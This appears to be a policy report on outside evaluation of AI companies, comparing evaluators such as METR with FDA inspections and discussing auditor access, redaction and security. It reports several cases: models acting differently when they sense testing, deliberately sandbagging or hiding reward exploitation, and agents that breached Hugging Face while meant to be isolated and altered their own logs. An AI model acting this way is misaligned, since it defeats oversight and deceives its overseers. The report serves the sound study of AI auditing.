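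Apollo also points to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic analyzed its activations and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations and to any tool the developer uses to make a model less aware of tests.

Apollo's evidence for the problem is stronger than its evidence that evaluators need white-box access to solve it. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which a standard interface doesn't give, but it didn't require access to activations. Apollo also tests models for a living, so it would benefit from a rule that gave evaluators more access. But Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehavior increased somewhat when it suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, an experiment no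 outside evaluator could have run through an ordinary API.

Test awareness also makes good behavior harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaves much less in tests, it may actually behave better, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine which, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

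### Measuring what deeper access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps an auditor, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and tested them on three tasks whose answers the researchers already knew.

| Task | What the auditor had to work out | Models audited | What helped most |
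|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Falsified responses | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access |
| Lies | Whether a model's reply was a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

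For each task, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's size, how much data it had, and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

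Deeper access barely helped with fairness, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was reasonably large. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has all the information needed to measure it.

Falsified responses were much harder to detect from outputs. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and the model rejects an auditor's application. To hide this, the bank sends the auditor the approval the model gave a different applicant. When Goyal and colleagues' auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUROC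 to about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing.

An evaluator who tests a language model through an API also has to trust that the answers come from that model. But the result for small classifiers doesn't transfer directly, because a page of text contains far more information than a yes or no and might reveal that another model wrote it. A developer willing to fake answers might also fake activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

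The lie-detection task used replies that language models gave after being told either to tell the truth or to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data didn't fully make up for a lack of access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, the auditor's AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 achieved with one layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC reached 0.98.

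How much an auditor needed access to the hidden layer also depended on the model. An auditor using only the text of the replies achieved an AUROC of 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model. A rule that gives evaluators enough access to one company's model may not give them enough access to another's.

The auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The AUROC for Meta's Llama on these lies was 0.49, no better than guessing. Additional transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and deeper access did the same for some of them. The likely reason is that the auditors had learned signs specific to models following an instruction to deceive. Since a real evaluator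 can't know in advance how a model might lie, 0.67 is probably a better estimate than 0.99 of how well such a detector would work in practice.

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 90% of the lies but also flags 10% of the honest replies. It will flag 9 lies and 99 honest replies. An evaluator would have to investigate all 108 before concluding that any of them is a lie.

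### Searching for planted flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams look for a flaw that researchers have deliberately put into a model. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how it was graded and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the team that failed had only API access, while access to the weights and training data led to success.

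Only one team had the lower level of access, so its failure could have been partly due to skill or luck. The result also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference. This matters to a developer deciding which to share, because sharing weights and sharing training data carry different risks.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger experiment with an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained each version not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses in each run. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. With tools that had another model write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. Tools for reading or altering activations helped with some versions but did worse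 overall than the prompting tools, and one activation tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

These results favor black-box testing, with some reservations. The most successful tool had the model continue raw text outside the normal chat format, which a developer's interface may not allow. The agent ran on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5 and often failed to use the clues it found, so a better investigator might have learned more from the activations. On the versions that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

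Permission to train a model seems more valuable when an evaluator suspects the model is hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. At first the investigators could prompt the models and examine their activations but not train them, and they classified one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

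Two out of five is still a poor result. But training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore every underperforming model to full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That's a minor drawback for an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model which decided for itself to underperform might be harder to restore than theirs.

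Other evidence for white-box access is weaker. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim found that deception detectors that could see a model's internals were only slightly better than those that couldn't. In Liu and Yang's experiments, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the relationships planted in the medical networks in all 39 runs once it had a calculation tool. It did as well when the tool gave it only the networks' predictions as when it could use their weights. However, the largest of those networks had 38,401 weights, and it's much easier to work out what such a small network does from its outputs than what a language model with billions of weights does.

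### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss rare failures. With only black-box access, they also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer those correctly without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access lets evaluators search for failures more efficiently. Documents and internal test results help them choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

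Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs. They point out that developers can use the same training data or methods to produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model. Querying it exposes few trade secrets, and lets the auditor test situations that haven't happened yet and use the same test on models with different designs. They think auditors often don't need full access to the development process, but accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that some audits require more access.

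These positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues when evaluators are looking for deception or hidden abilities. Evaluators did better at this when they could train the model, use its weights and training data, or access one hidden layer. But the experiments don't show that more white-box access is better in general. It hardly helped with fairness, and in AuditBench well-designed prompts beat the tools for examining activations.

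Cen and Alur's least convincing claim is that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice. They contrast AI systems with a company's hiring staff, who could hide their real preferences from an auditor. The contrast is fair for a simple program that scores job applications. But o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, much as hiring staff might behave better in front of an auditor.

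Their discussion of the burden of proof is more useful for comparing AI testing with drug regulation. If a model is presumed acceptable unless the auditor proves otherwise, the developer benefits from giving the auditor as little as possible, because a weak audit will rarely find enough evidence against the model. If the model is presumed unacceptable, the developer has a reason to provide whatever evidence will change the auditor's mind. The FDA puts the burden on the sponsor, whereas Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4.6 without a conclusion from Apollo.

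## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An evaluator inside a company can read internal test results, ask staff to explain them, and come across problems that nobody thought to mention. In 2026 a few evaluators, most of them from METR, began to get this access. Their visits are the closest thing AI has to an FDA site inspection, although the companies decided whether to allow the visits and kept considerable control over what the evaluators could study and publish.

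METR started by reviewing documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 was more limited. That report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey about how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence during other projects, but according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

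METR has also sent people into companies to look for weaknesses, and lists two such stays of three weeks each. In the first, reported in March 2026, a METR staff member tested part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported on a similar stay at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities at both companies. When the work at OpenAI began, the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Evaluators could not have discovered this by testing the model through an API, because it is a fact about OpenAI's procedures.

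### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", which roughly means AI agents working inside a company operating outside its control. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, so the findings were about two months old when published.

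METR's report opens with a statement that, except where the report indicates otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR has attached similar statements to its later reports from inside companies. Readers who trust METR can use these statements to learn whether a company removed a few product names or the main finding, since a report could look equally thorough in either case.

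A study of four rival companies also lets an evaluator compare how much each is willing to show. But the companies took part voluntarily, so one with more to hide could have declined, whereas a drug sponsor can't refuse scrutiny if it wants its product approved.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

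The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought.

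The extra visits improved the investigation. On the third, for instance, the investigators learned that a label that kept appearing in the logs was the name of an agent, not a stage in a project as they had thought. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR might have published the mistake.

OpenAI chose which period the investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13. They had seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore explain much of what had happened but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

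METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were meant to be isolated, that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that some had altered parts of their own logs. The alterations METR saw were small and appeared in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They still complicate the comparison with drug trials, because a clinic inspector has to consider whether staff forged a chart, while an AI evaluator also has to consider whether the agents being evaluated changed the records.

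Three people also couldn't read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in a few days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, and OpenAI raised its usual rate limits for METR. An ordinary outside evaluator, sharing an endpoint with other testers, could not have processed the same data in that time.

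OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. In its redaction statement, METR says that the public version omits nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted.

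OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that concern.

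### Accenture and the question of who pays

These visits all had an end date. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would be embedded, working inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organizations would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between uses.

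The first was Accenture, a large consulting company. Under an agreement Anthropic announced on September 18, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and look for signs that models are pursuing aims of their own. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Embedded evaluators are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. The announcement describes only plans, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

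Anthropic is also paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Drug sponsors pay for their trials and for much of the monitoring at their sites, but they don't choose or hire the FDA inspector. Accenture is big enough that one client's fees may not matter much to it, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models.

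METR's policy of refusing payment avoids part of this problem. METR can afford the policy because it has donors. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still depends on the companies for access, and free computing power is worth a lot of money to an evaluator.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed people who knew about the talks, reports that both companies were privately asking for much more control than those statements implied. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both still wanted strict control on October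 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies worried that evaluators who had worked inside one company could take its trade secrets to a rival, or publish something that helps a rival catch up. To prevent this, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

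Both measures would have drawbacks. An employee might not tell an evaluator about a safety problem if a colleague were sitting beside them. A ban on working at two companies would be reasonable for individuals, but one that covered whole organizations would have blocked much of METR's work in August, when METR was at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and had just begun an assessment at Anthropic. It could also prevent another study of several companies together.

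Reuters also reported that the information a company regards as a crucial secret may be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk, a difficulty that no contract can easily remove. Suppose a company has found a training method that doubles the rate at which its models improve. A rival would want to know about it, and so would an evaluator, because it is the main reason to worry about next year's models.

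Anthropic replied that the report didn't describe all of its arrangements. It lets evaluators it has worked with previously choose their methods and decide what to publish, but it reviews and approves reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. If that applies to Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, whose partnership was less than a month old, Anthropic both pays the firm and approves what it publishes. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

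According to Stan, Reuters also saw a contract that lets review firms publish companies' confidential details without their consent. Those terms would be far more generous than the ones METR has described for its own work.

On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them. Some of this information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

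Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly matching that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the publication terms, under which Anthropic can't veto a report. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted content.

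The right to call a redaction unjustified is important because, if evaluators could only say that something was missing, readers would have to guess whether the company had a good reason for removing it. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily access but not for authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't ask them to leave.

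### What METR learned about Anthropic's speed

METR's most revealing work inside a company so far concerns whether AI is speeding up AI development. If a model helps its developer build a better one sooner, and that one helps even more, progress could become very fast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities, therefore includes an early-warning threshold at a twofold acceleration in AI development.

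In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public report with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

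The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had a reason for leaning toward the lower side. But a reader told only that the number was below 2 might have imagined 1.2 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty was also far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the evidence was too weak to say confidently whether the number had reached 2.

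The difference affects whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment, went further and concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

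METR published the review on November 5 along with its own estimate of the acceleration. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's time. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It also saw measurements from several stages of training, the amount of computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

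Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and a clear way to grade the result, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a METR 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

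That interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

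Access to unreleased models made the trend easier to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone, which anyone can plot, could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no change in speed before or after. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and could date them by when most employees began using them. With those included, a lasting change in speed looked more likely than a single jump, and the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. A lasting increase in speed is much more worrying than a single jump, even though the estimate changed little.

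METR was less sure what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute at a faster rate, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that means AI contributes about 0.8 of the extra 1. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results.

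The assessment had two gaps. METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself, so it could not tell whether better elicitation would have raised their scores. Its agreement with Anthropic also included a check of how the company allocates computing power, but *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* reports that Anthropic removed this from the scope partway through. Only that September, Anthropic had said it wanted outside evaluators to monitor this allocation.

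### The evidence that readers couldn't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement very different from the ones from May and August. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

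Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help others do the same, which is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. But Anthropic also benefits from keeping the details secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish rather than just commercially valuable.

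Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers know that it relied on evidence besides benchmark trends. Without that disclosure, they would have seen a report based mostly on those trends, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and might have wondered why METR settled on 2.

However, readers can't learn from a redaction statement which conclusion the hidden evidence supports. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Someone who expects progress to slow would want to see that analysis more than any other part of the report.

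The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see the full report. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without requiring publication, which is closer to how the FDA works.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October, two months after METR started the work, were narrower. It is unclear how much of the redacted evidence those terms would have preserved, because they clearly allow Anthropic to redact details of a model's design but may or may not allow it to redact measurements of training progress.

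### Access and evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let evaluators in. The paper raised the question of how to make sure the results are useful. METR's November assessment supports the argument in the paper's title, because METR had more access than almost any evaluator before it, yet the public mostly got METR's opinion. That opinion is well informed, but a skeptic who thinks METR is too alarmed or too friendly with Anthropic has little new data to show it.

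Evaluators with access can also fail to produce evidence for more ordinary reasons. The investigators at OpenAI had over a thousand transcripts and too few people to read them. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat either the August investigation or the November assessment, because the material is still inside the companies.

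Some evidence is available only to people with access, such as the finding that Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report than in its public one. Anyone can check this finding by comparing two short passages, without having to trust METR's statistical judgment. Evaluators who expect heavy redaction may benefit from looking for more findings like this, where a single sentence or number can be checked against a public claim.

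### Compared with an FDA inspection

The table compares an FDA visit with METR's two most detailed engagements.

| | FDA site inspection | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | None needed; refusing entry is a crime | OpenAI invited the investigators, then invited them back twice | Anthropic agreed to the assessment |
| Scope | FDA chooses the sites and can examine conduct, results and analysis | OpenAI set the dates and excluded its own response | Anthropic could decline requests and dropped one agreed check |
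| Choice of records | Inspector picks the charts, sometimes from a sampling plan | OpenAI assembled the data and added more after METR objected | Anthropic supplied data, partly in answer to requests |
| Copying | Legal right to copy | Whatever OpenAI allowed | Whatever Anthropic allowed |
| Publication | FDA decides, but must protect trade secrets | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |

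METR had better access than an FDA inspector in some respects. An inspector typically spends several days at a clinic, usually after the trial has finished, while METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, including models that the company was still using to build new ones. An embedded evaluator who stays for years could learn far more about how a company works than an inspector learns about a clinic.

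Letting the company choose which records an evaluator sees is a significant weakness. Suppose a company has 1,000 test logs and 50 of them show a model behaving dangerously. An evaluator who picks 60 logs at random has about a 96% chance of getting at least one of the 50. If the company picks the 60, the chance could be anything, including zero. OpenAI seems to have acted in good faith, since it expanded the data when METR found them incomplete. But METR had to notice the problem first, and OpenAI could have refused.

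Copies matter when someone later doubts the findings. The heart attacks in the rosiglitazone trial could be recounted because the original records still existed and the FDA could insist on a new review. A critic who thinks METR miscalculated the 1.97 figure would need Anthropic's permission to see the private report, which is held at Anthropic.

The FDA's redactions kept Seife from identifying most of the trials with serious inspection findings, whereas METR's readers at least learn that evidence is missing and whether it mattered. But the redactions do less damage to the FDA's decisions, because the officials who decide on a drug can see everything the inspectors found and act on it. METR has no such power, so it has to persuade the company, the public or the government to act, and the public and the government have seen only what Anthropic let METR publish.

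## Protecting trade secrets and model weights during outside review

Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence in November 2026, partly to keep it from other developers. Redaction limits what the public sees, but developers also worry about what evaluators see, because an evaluator can get hacked, make a mistake, or later take a job with a rival. The FDA mostly solves a similar problem with drug sponsors' secrets by demanding the information and restricting what its staff may pass on.

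### The developers' objection

A developer has the most to lose from a leak of its weights. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model on rented computers and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that after Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. LLaMA was too weak to do great harm, but a leaked model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon would be far more dangerous.

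Training methods can leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who learns that a company doubled its training efficiency by filtering its data in a certain way could explain the idea to a rival in a minute. Even an honest evaluator who later joins that rival might steer colleagues toward the idea without meaning to.

The tests can also produce dangerous material. An evaluator who spends two weeks getting a helpful-only model to explain how to make a pathogen may end up with a transcript that is valuable to criminals. Sometimes the model causes harm directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions three incidents, reported in July 2026, in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems after a third party's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

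Every additional evaluator adds to the risk of a breach. If ten evaluators each had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Someone who stole a model's weights could start using them the same day. A leak is less of a threat to a drug sponsor, because someone who stole its application would still need a factory, regulatory approval and a way around the patents to sell the drug.

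### Two break-in attempts at METR

Evaluators' own security records give this objection some support. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier that year. It believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either, but considers both near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The software, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, using about $600,000 in credits. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use so much computing power that the heavy traffic and error messages seemed normal. It also didn't get a bill for the usage, because the models' developer had donated the credits.

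In May, hackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had put sensitive transcripts in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or saw any non-public data.

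METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and begun monitoring for unusual use of its API keys. Still, METR is one of the most experienced evaluators, and these were ordinary mistakes that a smaller organization could easily make.

The incidents also suggest that access is safer when evaluators don't hold the model's weights. The sensitive material METR lists includes API keys, transcripts and business secrets, but not weights, so a worse breach would probably not have given anyone a copy of a model, and a developer can cancel a stolen key. Developers' own employees are a risk too. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. If a developer already trusts thousands of employees with such information, trusting six evaluators adds relatively little risk, provided that it holds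 them to the same rules.

### How the FDA keeps sponsors' secrets

A sponsor can't withhold a drug's formula or manufacturing method from the FDA on the grounds that it is secret, but the law stops the agency from disclosing two main kinds of business information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable formula, process or device used to make a product, such as the exact temperature at which a factory coats its tablets. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable business information a company normally keeps private, such as a sales forecast.

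Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Information*, the FDA doesn't have to keep a document secret just because the sponsor marked it "confidential." The agency must disclose as much as it can while protecting trade secrets, personal privacy and its own internal deliberations. When it removes part of a document, it normally has to show how much it removed and cite the legal exemption there. Sponsors also can't take back records they have submitted, so the evidence remains available if someone questions the FDA's decision years later.

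Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, FDA employees who unlawfully disclose trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. The drug law also forbids anyone to reveal or profit from a secret manufacturing method obtained through the FDA's work. That ban still applies to reviewers after they leave, which matters because many join the industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that, of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Stealing an AI developer's trade secrets is a crime, but an evaluator who discloses one carelessly will usually face only a lawsuit for breach of contract.

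The FDA reveals little while reviewing a drug. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) kept the data in an application private until approval, even if the sponsor had announced the application. The FDA's commissioner could release a summary, for instance when outside advisers were to discuss the drug in public. After approval, the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports, and must do so within 30 days if the drug has a new active ingredient. It still keeps manufacturing methods and exact formulas confidential.

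For decades the FDA also kept most of its rejection letters secret, so the public had to rely on what drug companies chose to announce. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases included only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned the deaths.

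The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in July 2025, starting with about 200 for drugs that it had later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets from the letters. Investors and patients can now check a sponsor's announcement against the FDA's reasons. The 2001 rule would have made this difficult for a drug still awaiting approval. A rival can't copy a drug just by learning that the FDA rejected it, though the company would rather keep the rejection private.

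### The RUSI access-risk matrix

The report by Hurel and colleagues, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, is the most detailed public attempt to rate the security risks of giving AI evaluators access. Google supported the project. The researchers held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers, evaluators and security companies. The participants helped develop a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight kinds of risk, and they and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

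A "high" rating means that the access is a primary way to cause the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier to cause. In the table, "reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, and "lingering access" means access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

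| Access | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model, including fine-tuning | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use as a weapon; lingering access | Theft of the model; accidental exposure; stolen credentials |
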